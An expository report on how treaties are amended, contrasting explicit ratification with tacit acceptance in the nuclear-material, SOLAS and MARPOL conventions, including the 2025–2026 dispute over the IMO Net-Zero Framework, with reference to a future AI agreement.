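# Treaty procedures that avoid amendment and ratification delays, and their use for an AI agreement

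## Why changing a treaty usually takes years

A treaty is a binding agreement under international law between states, called its Parties. A body such as the European Union can also be a Party. The Parties change a treaty's text by amending it. Under most treaties, an amendment takes effect for a Party only after that Party has separately consented to it, often after a vote in its parliament. If a treaty has a hundred or more Parties, collecting enough consents can take a decade.

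The delay matters most when the subject of a treaty keeps changing. Binder (2024), in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, writes that treaties tend to "freeze" the law at the moment of their adoption, and she includes new information technologies, the environment and climate change among the fields where rules need rapid and continuous updating. Governments negotiating an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same difficulty. For example, a limit on the computing power used to train a model could be out of date before enough parliaments had approved it. States have already agreed to procedures that let changes take effect sooner in shipping, aviation, ozone protection, drug control and health. An amendment made without any of these procedures shows how much time they save.

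### One amendment from start to finish

The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material obliged its Parties to protect nuclear material used for peaceful purposes during international transport, but it did not cover nuclear plants or the same material in domestic use or storage. Work on closing that gap began in 1999. According to *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency's Director General first convened a meeting of experts to discuss whether the convention needed revising. On 23 May 2001, the experts concluded that the protection regime clearly needed strengthening and that an amendment should be part of the remedy.

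The Parties adopted the amendment on 8 July 2005, after six years had already passed. Adoption fixes the text, but it usually doesn't bind anyone by itself.

The next step was ratification, a state's formal consent to a treaty or an amendment. A state ratifies by depositing a document with the depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty and sends out the notices that start legal deadlines. For this convention, the depositary is the IAEA's Director General. The amendment was to enter into force, or become legally binding, 30 days after two-thirds of the Parties had ratified it. Lawyers call such a rule explicit acceptance, because only active acceptances count. A Party that does nothing, whether because it opposes the change or because its parliament is busy, delays the change as much as one that refuses.

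The convention had 152 Parties, so the amendment needed 102 ratifications. Governments at a nuclear security summit in Seoul in March 2012 pledged to seek entry into force by March 2014, but they missed that date by two years. Only 84 Parties had approved the amendment by February 2015, according to Reif's *Obama Signs Nuclear Security Legislation* (2015). The IAEA's *Key Nuclear Security Agreement to Enter Into Force on 8 May* reports that Nicaragua supplied the last ratification needed, on 8 April 2016. "It has taken us nearly 11 years to get here," the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said in World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016). He was counting from adoption; counting from 1999, it took about 17 years. The IAEA measured the two-thirds threshold against current membership, so states that joined the old convention without the amendment during the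 wait raised the number of ratifications needed.

The United States shows how ratification by a single Party can take ten years. President George W. Bush's administration sent the amendment to the Senate in September 2007, more than two years after adoption, and the Senate approved it by a wide margin a year later. But the amendment required Parties to criminalize certain acts, including nuclear smuggling and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, so Congress had to update the criminal code before the United States could ratify. This step is called domestic implementation, which means adopting the national laws or regulations that make an international duty binding on companies and people.

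Reif traces the bill from March 2010, when the Obama administration submitted a draft. The House of Representatives passed versions in 2012 and 2013, while the two leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee disagreed over whether the law should allow the death penalty for a lethal act of nuclear terrorism and wiretaps to investigate the new crimes. In 2015 the House committee got around the deadlock by attaching the provisions to a surveillance reform, the USA Freedom Act, which President Obama signed on 2 June. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016), the United States deposited its ratification on 31 July 2015. It had taken ten years to ratify, and spent nearly seven of them passing a domestic statute after the Senate had already agreed to the amendment.

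Other states take these steps in a different order. UN News' *New amendment on safeguarding nuclear facilities comes into force* reports that Spain ratified in 2007 and updated its regulations for protecting nuclear material and facilities in 2011 and 2015. The date of entry into force is a poor guide to when nuclear plant operators face a new rule, because some countries already have the rule by then and others adopt it years later or never. When the amendment took effect, 50 Parties to the convention had not joined it.

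### The default rules, and why two texts can apply at once

Those 50 Parties had a right to stay with the old text. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how treaties work, protects that right and has been in force since 1980. Its Article 39 states the general principle that a treaty's Parties may amend it by agreement.

Article 40 covers treaties among many states. Anyone proposing an amendment for all the Parties must notify all the contracting states, and each of them has a right to help decide how to respond and to help negotiate any amendment. The amendment binds only the states that accept it. Unless it says otherwise, a state that joins the treaty after the amendment has entered into force becomes a Party to the amended text, but the original text governs its relations with Parties that have not accepted the amendment.

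Article 41 lets a smaller group of Parties change the treaty among themselves if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor forbids it, they may still do so, provided that the change does not affect the other Parties' rights and duties or undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. The group must notify the other Parties.

These rules apply only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. This exception is the legal basis for the faster procedures, because it lets states agree, when they join a treaty, to consent to later changes in some other way.

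Two texts coexist because Article 40 applies together with Article 30, which covers successive treaties. If states A and B accept an amendment and C does not, A and B owe each other the new obligations. C's relations with A and with B remain under the old text, the only one that both sides have accepted. The political scientists Bélanger and Morin (2023) measure this effect in *Treaty amendment procedures* by counting pairs of states. A treaty with six Parties has 15 pairs. If one Party stays out of an amendment, 5 pairs remain under the old text, and if two stay out, 9 do.

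A treaty with *n* Parties has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of Parties, and if *m* Parties accept an amendment, the new text governs *m*(*m* − 1)/2 of those pairs. For a large treaty the share is close to (*m*/*n*)², so acceptance by two-thirds of the Parties brings only about four-ninths of the pairs under the new text. When the nuclear amendment entered into force, 102 of 152 Parties had accepted it, and the new text governed 45% of the pairs. Pairs are a rough measure here, because a state guards its own power plants whoever its treaty partners are. The IAEA decided not to use the convention's new title until every Party has accepted the amendment, since the title could give the impression that there were two separate conventions to choose from. Acceptance has been much more uneven under the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants.

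Courts can keep a treaty up to date only to a small extent. Binder explains that judges may read a broad term such as "commerce" in its present-day sense and can take the Parties' later practice into account, but they cannot go beyond the wording, and revision remains a matter for negotiation. Her main example is a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a 1977 treaty on damming the Danube. In 1997 the International Court of Justice declined to let Slovakia carry out an approximation of the agreed project and told the two states to negotiate a solution. Although the treaty had only two Parties, they had still not found a solution when Binder wrote, more than 25 years later.

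### What 691 environmental treaties provide

Treaties may set their own amendment rules instead of following the default ones. Bélanger and Morin, writing in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, examined 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015. Just under half, 335 agreements, had rules for amending the main text or the annexes, which hold technical detail or lists. Many had more than one procedure, typically with an easier one for annexes, for a total of 491 procedures.

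They coded every procedure on three points:

- how the Parties adopt an amendment (unanimity, consensus or some majority);
- whose acceptance, active or silent, brings it into force;
- whom it binds once it is in force.

Where a treaty did not address a point, Bélanger and Morin generally took the answer from the Vienna Convention. The possible answers gave 124 combinations, of which 52 occurred in practice. They then merged similar combinations into four types.

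| Type | What a single Party can block | Whom the amendment binds | Share of the 491 procedures | Average number of amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | The amendment, for everyone | All Parties | 33.8% | 0.87 |
| Soft Veto | Adoption; after that, only its own participation | Parties that accept | 20.4% | 0.62 |
| Soft Majority | Only its own participation | Parties that accept or do not opt out | 39.3% | 2.75 |
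| Hard Majority | Nothing | All Parties that remain in the treaty | 6.1% | 1.40 |

An Arctic agreement on oil spills has a Hard Veto. All Parties must agree to an amendment in writing, and it takes effect 120 days after the last of them confirms that its internal procedures are complete. The treaty on plant genetic resources for food and agriculture has a Soft Veto. Its Parties adopt amendments by consensus, two-thirds must then ratify, and the amendment applies only among those that have ratified it. The United Nations climate convention falls under Soft Majority because three-quarters of the Parties voting can adopt an amendment if consensus fails, but a state that voted against it can choose not to accept it. The tropical timber agreement of 2006 falls under Hard Majority. Once enough members have accepted an amendment, the rest have 90 days to accept it or they cease to be members.

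Bélanger and Morin explain these designs as a trade-off among control, adaptability and flexibility. Control is a state's power over changes to the treaty. Adaptability is how easily states can get the changes they want, and flexibility is how easily one state can have obligations that differ from the others'. A state gives up some control to gain adaptability, and it asks for flexibility to protect itself if it is outvoted.

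Consent is narrower than control because it concerns only changes to a state's own obligations. A government outvoted under a Soft Majority procedure loses control, because the treaty changes against its wishes, but keeps its right of consent, because the change does not bind it. This helps explain why states accept majority voting as often as they do, and why the result is so often a treaty with two texts. Procedures that also take away consent are rare. Bélanger and Morin found 16 that could bind an unwilling Party that stayed in the treaty. Most of these concern narrow or minor matters, and they report that none of the few treaties where such a procedure could impose substantial duties had ever been amended.

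Amendment procedures have not generally become easier. Few new environmental treaties had amendment clauses in the 1950s and most now do, but the mix of procedure types has hardly changed. Procedures that give every Party a veto, at adoption or later, still make up 54% of the total.

Procedures differ markedly with a treaty's membership. Treaties that have the United States or Russia as Parties are more likely to have Hard Veto procedures and less likely to have Hard Majority ones. Bélanger and Morin suggest that a powerful state with a strong bargaining position sees little reason to exchange it for one vote among many. China's treaties lean towards Soft Majority procedures. This may reflect which treaties China joins more than its preferences, since it has signed fewer than the other states compared (90, against an average of 174) and mostly large ones. An AI agreement would probably need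 both the United States and China, and the American record of keeping vetoes suggests that an easy amendment procedure would be hard to secure.

All these figures are correlations. Treaties with Soft Majority procedures have been amended about three times as often as those with Hard Vetoes, but they are also larger (a median of 38 Parties against 8), and more of their procedures apply to annexes, where lists and quotas need regular revision. Drafters who expected frequent changes may well have chosen an easier procedure for that reason, so the need for changes could partly explain both the choice of procedure and the number of amendments.

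More importantly, the figures count amendments and do not measure how long each one took. The four types are not designed to separate fast procedures from slow ones, because Bélanger and Morin merged rules that require active ratification with rules that treat silence as acceptance. Under the nuclear convention, for example, two-thirds of the Parties can adopt an amendment, which enters into force once two-thirds have ratified it and binds only those that ratify. These rules fit the Soft Majority type, which has the most amendments per treaty, but the convention's amendment still took almost 11 years.

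*Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) applied event history analysis, a statistical method for studying when events occur, to 371 environmental agreements. States adapted a treaty more often when fewer signatories than expected had ratified it, when many new states had joined, and when it had strong institutions or clauses that anticipated later change. The frequency varied widely. The 1979 convention on migratory species was first adapted within six years and ten more times after that, while the 1977 convention against hostile environmental modification has never been adapted, despite new techniques for modifying the environment. The study measures how often states change their treaties, but not how long an adopted change takes to become law.

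### Where time can be saved

The nuclear amendment's longest delay, from July 2005 to April 2016, came from waiting for two-thirds of the Parties to act.

One remedy is tacit acceptance, which the main shipping conventions use. An adopted amendment takes effect on a set date, without ratification, unless enough Parties object first. In February 2015, 68 Parties to the nuclear convention had not approved the amendment, and all of them counted against it because the convention required explicit acceptance. A tacit rule would have counted only those prepared to object in writing, and it seems unlikely that most of the 68 felt so strongly. Such rules often include an opt-out, which lets a Party avoid being bound by the change by objecting to it, rejecting it or entering a reservation. A state can therefore keep its right of consent, though it has to act to use it.

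States can also agree, when they join the treaty, to let a council or a meeting of the Parties set binding rules later, within certain limits and without a new round of ratifications. This has a political drawback. Binder observes that when governments settle the next steps at the annual climate conferences, generally without parliamentary approval, responsibility moves from legislatures to executives. Parliaments may tolerate this more easily for technical standards and lists than for fundamental new obligations, which is one reason to put the parts of a treaty that will need updating into an annex.

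A third possibility is provisional application, which Article 25 of the Vienna Convention permits. States can apply all or part of a treaty or an amendment before it is in force for them, while the usual ratification process continues.

None of these methods changes national law. If silence had counted as acceptance and the nuclear amendment had entered into force in mid-2006, a year after its adoption, the United States would have had to either object or accept obligations that its criminal code did not meet until nine years later.

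These procedures also don't shorten the negotiation before adoption. The six years from 1999 to 2005 would have been the same under tacit acceptance or provisional application. A small council may bargain faster than a conference of 152 states, but its members still have to agree on a text before they can vote. Faster procedures might even lengthen the negotiation. Bélanger and Morin point out that when ratification is still to come, a government can approve an amendment under pressure from its peers, knowing that it will never ratify. If silence will bind it instead, a reluctant government has more reason to fight the proposal before adoption.

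## Tacit acceptance in the shipping conventions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, turned to tacit acceptance after explicit acceptance had failed six times in a row. The failures all involved the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which sets minimum standards for building, equipping and operating ships. Governments adopted a new version of SOLAS in 1960, and it entered into force in 1965. They meant to keep it current through regular amendments and adopted six sets, in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. According to IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to how the agency's treaties work, none of them gained enough acceptances to enter into force.

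The early shipping treaties usually required two-thirds of the Parties to accept an amendment, so each new Party made the treaty harder to change. Amending a successful treaty could take more acceptances than bringing it into force had. The present version of SOLAS, for example, needed 25 states with half of the world's merchant tonnage between them to enter into force. It later had 148 Parties, according to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security*, so a two-thirds rule would require 99 acceptances.

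In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that included all the stalled amendments and a new amendment procedure. WMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* describes the procedure as a way to make changes within a "specified (and acceptably short) period of time". The convention entered into force on 25 May 1980, so changes that governments had agreed in 1966 took about 14 years to become binding.

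### Article VIII step by step

Article VIII of the 1974 convention contains the new procedure. It covers the technical annex, except for the annex's first chapter. The maritime law database i-law reproduces the text in i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life*, and the steps are as follows:

1. A Party proposes an amendment. The IMO's Secretary-General, who is also the depositary's head, circulates it to all Parties and all IMO members at least six months before the debate.
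2. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every Party can take part and vote, even one that does not belong to the IMO. Adoption requires two-thirds of the Parties present and voting, and at least one-third of all Parties must be present.
3. The Secretary-General sends the adopted text to all Parties for acceptance. They have two years to object, unless the same two-thirds majority sets a different period, which cannot be shorter than one year.
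4. At the end of the period the amendment counts as accepted. Two things can prevent this: objections from more than one-third of the Parties, or objections from Parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage.
5. Six months later, the amendment enters into force for every Party except those that objected and have not withdrawn their objections.

An amendment therefore takes at least 18 months from adoption to enter into force, and at least 24 months from circulation. If the committee leaves the two-year period in place, entry into force takes about 30 months from adoption.

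With 148 Parties, explicit acceptance would require 99 governments to act in favour of an amendment, while under the tacit rule 50 would have to object to block it. A quorum in the committee is 50 Parties, so if only 50 attend and all of them vote, 34 governments could in principle adopt an amendment that binds 148 unless 50 object in writing.

The tonnage test protects the states with the most ships. Shipowners register much of the world's fleet under a few flags, including those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, so a small group of governments could block an amendment that nearly every other government wanted.

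An objection counts toward the total that could block an amendment, and if the amendment takes effect anyway, the objecting state is not bound by it. A government therefore keeps its right of consent, but objecting can put its shipowners at a disadvantage. Ships carry certificates showing that they meet the convention's standards, and foreign ports normally accept them. Once a state has objected to an amendment, the Parties bound by it no longer have to recognize that state's certificates on the matters the amendment covers. When France joined the convention, it entered a reservation declaring that this provision was contrary to international law and that France would not let others invoke it against French ships.

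Before the amendment enters into force, a Party that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, or longer if the committee allowed for that when it adopted the amendment. Other Parties must keep recognizing its certificates during the exemption.

Both options appear in i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended*, which lists close to 60 sets of amendments adopted between 1981 and 2018. The United Kingdom objected in December 1993 to an amendment of April 1992. Panama was exempt from one regulation until January 1997, a year after it took effect for others, and another amendment took effect a year late for Egypt. The list contains no other cases. This suggests that governments settle most disagreements before the vote, or that the certificate rule deters them from using either option.

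Under Article X, if a state joins SOLAS after an amendment is deemed accepted, it joins the treaty as amended. New members therefore cannot delay an amendment the way they did under the nuclear convention. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, its rules on ship structure apply only to ships whose construction begins on or after the date it enters into force. Since ships stay in service for decades, a rule can bind every Party for years before most of the fleet meets it.

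Tacit acceptance lets the committee update the technical rules quickly, but it does not cover the whole treaty. Amendments to the articles, and to the general provisions in Chapter I of the annex, still need active acceptance by two-thirds of the Parties, and they bind only the Parties that accept them. This includes amendments to Article VIII, which sets out the amendment procedures, so the committee cannot use tacit acceptance to give itself more power.

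### A shorter minimum for pollution rules

The 1973 International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) has a similar procedure. Its *Article 16*, as reproduced on acts.co.za from the South African statute that incorporates the convention, sets the minimum objection period at ten months instead of twelve.

| | SOLAS, technical annex | MARPOL, annexes and appendices under the tacit procedure |
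|---|---|---|
| Circulation before the debate | At least 6 months | At least 6 months |
| Vote needed for adoption | Two-thirds of Parties present and voting | Two-thirds of Parties present and voting |
| Objection period | 2 years by default, at least 1 year | At least 10 months |
| Objections that block the amendment | More than one-third of Parties, or half of world tonnage | At least one-third of Parties, or half of world tonnage |
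| Wait after acceptance | 6 months | 6 months |
| Minimum from adoption to entry into force | 18 months | 16 months |
| Minimum from circulation to entry into force | 24 months | 22 months |

The committee in charge of MARPOL has achieved nearly all of that saving. In October 2016 it adopted rules requiring ships to collect data on the fuel they burn. The resolution, published by the IMO, set 1 September 2017 as the date on which the amendment would count as accepted, and the rules entered into force on 1 March 2018, 16 months after adoption. The committee does not usually act this quickly. In April 2025 it adopted changes to the technical code on nitrogen oxide emissions from ship engines, and according to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session*, it gave Parties until 1 September 2026 to object. After the fixed six months, the changes would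 enter into force on 1 March 2027, almost two years after adoption.

MARPOL also gives governments more ways to require explicit acceptance. When the committee adopts an amendment to an annex, it can decide that the amendment will need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the Parties, with half of world tonnage between them. This option became important in the dispute over the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to regulate ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The committee does not have this option for appendices, which contain the most detailed material and always follow the tacit procedure.

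A single Party can also opt out of tacit acceptance for an annex amendment by notifying the Secretary-General, at any time before the amendment enters into force, that its express approval will be necessary. The amendment then goes ahead for the others but does not bind that Party unless it approves. A government whose constitution requires a vote in parliament can use this procedure to stay in the system without objecting to the amendment.

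A new annex needs explicit acceptance, as does a change to the articles. Drafters who expect a treaty to cover new subjects later would therefore gain little from this kind of tacit acceptance rule unless they created the relevant annex at the start, even if only in outline.

### The ship and port security code

The attacks of 11 September 2001 tested how fast the SOLAS procedure could work when most governments agreed. Governments responded with the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, which requires security assessments, security plans and trained security officers for ships and the ports that serve them. The Code's preamble, reproduced in *Regulation (EC) No 725/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), describes how they prepared it.

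In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the IMO's Assembly, which includes all its members, agreed unanimously to develop new security measures and to hold a conference in December 2002 to adopt them. The Maritime Safety Committee held its first extraordinary session the same month and set up a working group to meet between its regular sessions. The group met in February 2002, the committee considered its results in May, and the group met again in September. The committee settled the final text in December, immediately before the conference opened on the 9th.

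The conference adopted the amendments on 12 December 2002 (Panama Ship Registry, *IMO Instruments*), and they entered into force on 1 July 2004. Drafting had taken about 13 months, and the wait after adoption took another 18 and a half. The code became binding almost 34 months after the attacks.

The procedure also influenced which treaty governments used. SOLAS was about ships, and port security was not an obvious part of it. Governments agreed to extend it to ports because, in the words of the preamble, it "offered the speediest means" of bringing the measures into force. A separate treaty on port security would have needed ratification by each state. But using SOLAS also narrowed what the measures covered. Governments limited the port rules to the area where ship and port meet, left wider port security to further work with the International Labour Organization, and left out the response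 to an attack and the clean-up after it.

The code bound every Party to SOLAS, though its preamble acknowledged that it could be a significant additional burden for some governments. Since the code took effect on 1 July 2004, port authorities have been able to detain, expel or refuse entry to a ship without a valid security certificate. According to the IMO's guide to the code, the aim is to make sure that such ships "find themselves out of the market in the shortest possible time". A government that objected would not have been legally bound, but its ships would still have risked delays in foreign ports.

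Some work remained after entry into force. The code has a mandatory part and a part that is only guidance. Some equipment had later deadlines. Most ships had to have a security alarm by 2004, and the rest by 2006. On 31 March 2004, three months before the deadline, the European Union adopted the regulation that made the code part of its own law, so it spent most of the 18 months on domestic implementation.

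### The six-month objection period that governments have not used

Governments had a way to shorten the wait for the security code. A 1994 SOLAS conference passed a resolution allowing an objection period of six months in exceptional circumstances, half the usual minimum. Because amendments enter into force a fixed six months after the objection period ends, one could then take effect a year after adoption. The legal basis seems to be Article VIII, which applies the normal timetable to amendments adopted by a special conference "unless the Conference decides otherwise". The committee can never set an objection period shorter than one year. At least one-third of the Parties must support a request for a special conference.

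No conference appears to have used the shorter period. An early opportunity came after the ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic in September 1994, killing 852 people. IMO's *Resolution 1 of the Conference of Contracting Governments* (1995) records that governments adopted new safety rules for this type of ferry on 29 November 1995. The rules entered into force 19 months later, on 1 July 1997. The conference amendments of November 1997 and the security code also took the ordinary time. None of the amendments in i-law's list, which runs to 2018, took effect less than 18 months after adoption.

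In the most telling case, the security code, governments did not shorten the objection period. They had chosen SOLAS for its speed, their conference had the power to shorten the period, and few of them would have disputed that the circumstances were exceptional. Cutting six months would have brought the code into force at the start of 2004, before the European Union had adopted its regulation, and would have given thousands of ships and ports about a year to get their plans approved, instead of 18 months. Most likely, governments needed the 18 months to prepare and the objection period was no longer delaying them.

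### The same organization under explicit acceptance

The IMO Convention of 1948, the IMO's founding treaty, is a useful comparison because largely the same governments amend it by the older method. The Assembly adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority. Two-thirds of all members must then actively accept it, and it enters into force for every member 12 months later. A member unwilling to be bound by the change can announce its withdrawal from the organization in the first 60 days of that period. Bélanger and Morin call this a Hard Majority procedure.

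The Assembly adopted amendments on 7 November 1991 to give the committee on port formalities a permanent place in the convention. They entered into force 17 years later, on 7 December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. Amendments to enlarge the IMO's governing Council took nine years to enter into force, from 4 November 1993 to 7 November 2002, according to i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention, 1993*.

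The most recent set of amendments is still not in force. On 8 December 2021 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 40 to 52 members, lengthen their terms and recognize the Arabic, Chinese and Russian texts of the convention as authentic. According to IMO (2025), 117 acceptances are needed. UN Treaty Collection's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* lists 35, with seven in 2022, 16 in 2023, eight in 2024 and four in 2025, the last of them from Oman on 1 December. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* listed the same 35 in June 2026. In July 2026, *IMO Council, 137th Session* (2026), a report by the ship managers' association InterManager, described a Council of 40 elected by 176 members. Even if all the missing acceptances arrived at once, the Council would not be enlarged for another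 year.

A technical rule adopted later than these amendments took effect sooner. On 28 April 2022 the Maritime Safety Committee changed the SOLAS requirements for emergency electrical power, and the change took effect on 1 January 2024. By then, 23 states had accepted the amendments on the new Council.

The two kinds of amendment differ in subject matter as well as procedure. Nobody's safety depends on the size of the Council, and a government without hopes of a seat has little reason to put the matter before its parliament. Still, the delay shows how much explicit acceptance depends on governments' attention. The Assembly supported the change by a majority of at least two-thirds, and the Council has approved a draft resolution urging members to accept it, yet most governments have not acted. IMO's *Council, 135th session (C 135)* (2025) lists amendments to other IMO treaties, from 2008,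 2009 and 2013, that also require explicit acceptance and had not entered into force.

### Why governments slowed SOLAS down again

Amendments became frequent once they were easy to bring into force. Between 2006 and 2017, new SOLAS rules took effect on about 20 dates, often twice a year, in January and July. Each date could mean new national regulations, new equipment and new instructions for crews and inspectors.

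In May 2014 the Maritime Safety Committee decided to group the changes. IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) revived a four-year cycle that the committee had first agreed in 1991 and later let lapse. Amendments would normally take effect together on 1 January 2020, 1 January 2024 and every four years after that. Codes with their own schedules, such as the one on dangerous goods, stay outside the cycle. The guidance does not explain the choice, but the crowded calendar suggests that governments and shipowners wanted to prepare for one large set of changes instead of many small ones.

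The delay can be long. The convention requires at least 18 months between adoption and entry into force, so amendments had to be adopted by 1 July 2018 to take effect in January 2020. An amendment adopted one day later would ordinarily take effect in January 2024, after 66 months instead of 18. If the committee adopted amendments at an even rate, the average wait would be 42 months, more than twice the legal minimum.

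The dates since then match this pattern. Amendments adopted in May 2016 took effect in January 2020, more than three and a half years later. The changes to the chapter on ship construction that took effect in January 2024 included sets that the committee had adopted in November 2020, May 2021 and April 2022, between 20 and 38 months earlier. All of these amendments could have taken effect sooner under tacit acceptance, but governments preferred a predictable timetable.

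The guidance allows exceptions to the four-year schedule in two situations. The first is a serious accident, or a near miss that could have become one, where similar incidents are likely to affect a significant part of the world's fleet and existing rules are inadequate or absent. The second is a change in another body's rules that cannot wait for the next cycle. The convention's 18-month minimum still applies in both situations, so a rule written in response to an accident would take effect no sooner than 18 months after adoption.

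The committee has departed from the cycle. A new duty to report containers lost at sea took effect on 1 January 2026, halfway between the cycle's 2024 and 2028 dates (IMO, *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*, 2026).

### Letting national law follow the treaty

Tacit acceptance can bind a state on a fixed date whether or not its own law is ready. The United Kingdom deals with this through ambulatory reference, in which a national regulation refers to a treaty including any amendments made after the regulation. An ordinary reference covers only the version of the treaty that existed when the minister signed the regulation, so every later amendment needs another regulation.

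Parliament created the power in the Deregulation Act 2015. According to the official notes on *Section 106* of that act, the power covers all regulations made under the Merchant Shipping Act 1995. Under the new provision in the 1995 act, *Power to make ambulatory references to international instruments*, the minister can still choose to tie a regulation to a fixed text. The provision does not apply to European Union law.

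The Maritime and Coastguard Agency describes a use of this power in *MIN 704(M) Amendments to SOLAS Chapter II-1* (2023). Regulations made in 2023 refer directly to the SOLAS chapter on ship construction, and their Regulation 6 gives automatic effect to future amendments. The three sets of amendments from 2020, 2021 and 2022 therefore became British law without further legislation on 1 January 2024, the day they entered into force internationally. The government only had to announce them in advance, through a statement to both Houses of Parliament and a notice to the shipping industry. Ships built before 2009 follow a separate notice that is not updated automatically.

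This removes almost all domestic delay of the kind that held up American ratification of the nuclear amendment. It also removes a chance to reconsider, because Parliament agrees to the method once and then learns of each new rule through a statement. If ministers dislike an amendment, they must either say so at the IMO before the objection period ends, as the United Kingdom did in 1993, or change the regulation at home and risk breaking the treaty.

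The government still relies on the power. *The Merchant Shipping Safety of Navigation Regulations 2027*, a draft that would apply the SOLAS chapter on navigation, also cites it. But ambulatory reference works only where ministers already have authority to regulate the subject. A British government paper, *International conventions*, explains that ministers lost some of that authority when the country left the European Union and can no longer implement every foreseeable amendment to the maritime conventions. It proposes new powers over seafarers' employment, training and certification, which Parliament would have to grant before regulations on those subjects could follow the treaties.

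## The dispute over shipping emissions rules in 2025 and 2026

Governments had long used MARPOL's tacit procedure for technical matters such as fuel reporting and engine standards. In 2025 they tried to use it for a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States proposed requiring explicit acceptance of the new rules instead, and by December 2026 governments had twice postponed deciding whether to adopt them.

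### The plan that governments approved in April 2025

In 2023 the IMO's members set a target of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping by or around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was their plan for reaching it. The committee in charge of MARPOL approved the framework's legal text in April 2025 as a new chapter of Annex VI, the part of the convention on air pollution (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025*, 2025).

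According to the IMO, the rules would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of the industry's emissions. Each ship would have to keep its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy within limits that tightened every year. A ship that exceeded its limits could use credits from cleaner ships or pay into a new IMO fund. The fund would reward ships that used the cleanest fuels and would help developing countries. For ships that exceeded the looser of two limits, the April text set a price of $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026). These payments became the main point of dispute.

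Approval allowed the IMO to circulate the draft for the required six months before an extraordinary session in October, where governments would vote on adoption. The text was still neither final nor binding. The committee can approve a draft by a simple majority of the members voting. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the international shipping association BIMCO, describes the support in April as "less than impressive". Many states with strong views abstained, and the United States did not attend.

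The timetable after October was tight. *Significant outcomes from MEPC 83*, a summary by the British ship classification society Lloyd's Register, gives 1 March 2027 as the planned date of entry into force, just over 16 months after the October session. BIMCO expected a date later in 2027. The draft set 1 January 2028 as the date when ships would have to start monitoring their emissions under the new rules.

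### Who could vote, and who could still block the rules

Adoption needed a much larger majority than approval had. Only Parties to Annex VI could vote, which excluded about 70 of the IMO's 176 members. The IMO counts 108 Parties, which together have over 97% of the world's merchant tonnage. Two-thirds of the Parties present and voting had to be in favour, not counting abstentions. If all 108 had voted yes or no, supporters would have needed 72 votes.

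Even if that vote had succeeded, 36 Parties could still have objected after adoption and stopped the amendment, as could a few states that together had half of the world's tonnage. This was a realistic danger, since The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that large flag states had joined the opposition by December 2026.

### The proposal to require explicit acceptance

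The United States rejected the draft in August 2025, calling it a "global carbon tax on Americans". Before the October session, three cabinet members warned that shipping costs could rise by 10% or more. According to Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*, they also listed steps the government might take against countries that supported the framework, such as barring their ships from American ports and restricting visas.

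The session opened on 14 October. The next day, the United States proposed that the amendment take effect only after governments actively accepted it (Wittels, 2025, *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*). MARPOL already gave the committee that option. BIMCO reports that many states supported the proposal, while others insisted on the usual procedure. The drafting group included both options in its text, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

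Blocking an amendment takes almost the same number of Parties under either procedure. Under tacit acceptance, 36 of the 108 Parties would have had to object in writing. Under explicit acceptance, supporters would have needed 72 acceptances, so 37 Parties could have stopped the amendment by doing nothing. A government that did not want to take sides would have counted in favour under tacit acceptance and against under explicit acceptance. The American threats probably increased this difference. A government that feared port charges or visa restrictions could have stayed silent under tacit acceptance, but under explicit acceptance it would have had to send the IMO a formal notice of its support.

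The draft's fixed dates were also a problem. BIMCO points out that the drafters expected tacit acceptance and set dates that followed directly after the 16-month wait. With explicit acceptance, the rules would have had no set date for entry into force and might never have taken effect. If the last acceptance had arrived in 2030, for example, the rules would have become binding two years after the first monitoring year was supposed to start. BIMCO thought it unclear when such requirements would apply and could not rule out that some would be retroactive. The drafters could have avoided this by counting the deadlines from entry into force, but shipowners and fuel producers would then have had no dates to plan for.

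Opting out of the amendment would have done little to reduce the costs the United States complained of. The rules would have covered ships under any flag, and port authorities can inspect foreign ships. Foreign ships carrying American imports and exports would have faced the charge even if the United States had not been bound.

### Could a technical procedure impose a charge?

Opponents objected to the framework's inclusion in MARPOL as well as to its cost. During drafting, several governments argued that an economic measure went beyond the convention's scope. In November 2026, some delegations still held that any system of mandatory contributions fell outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

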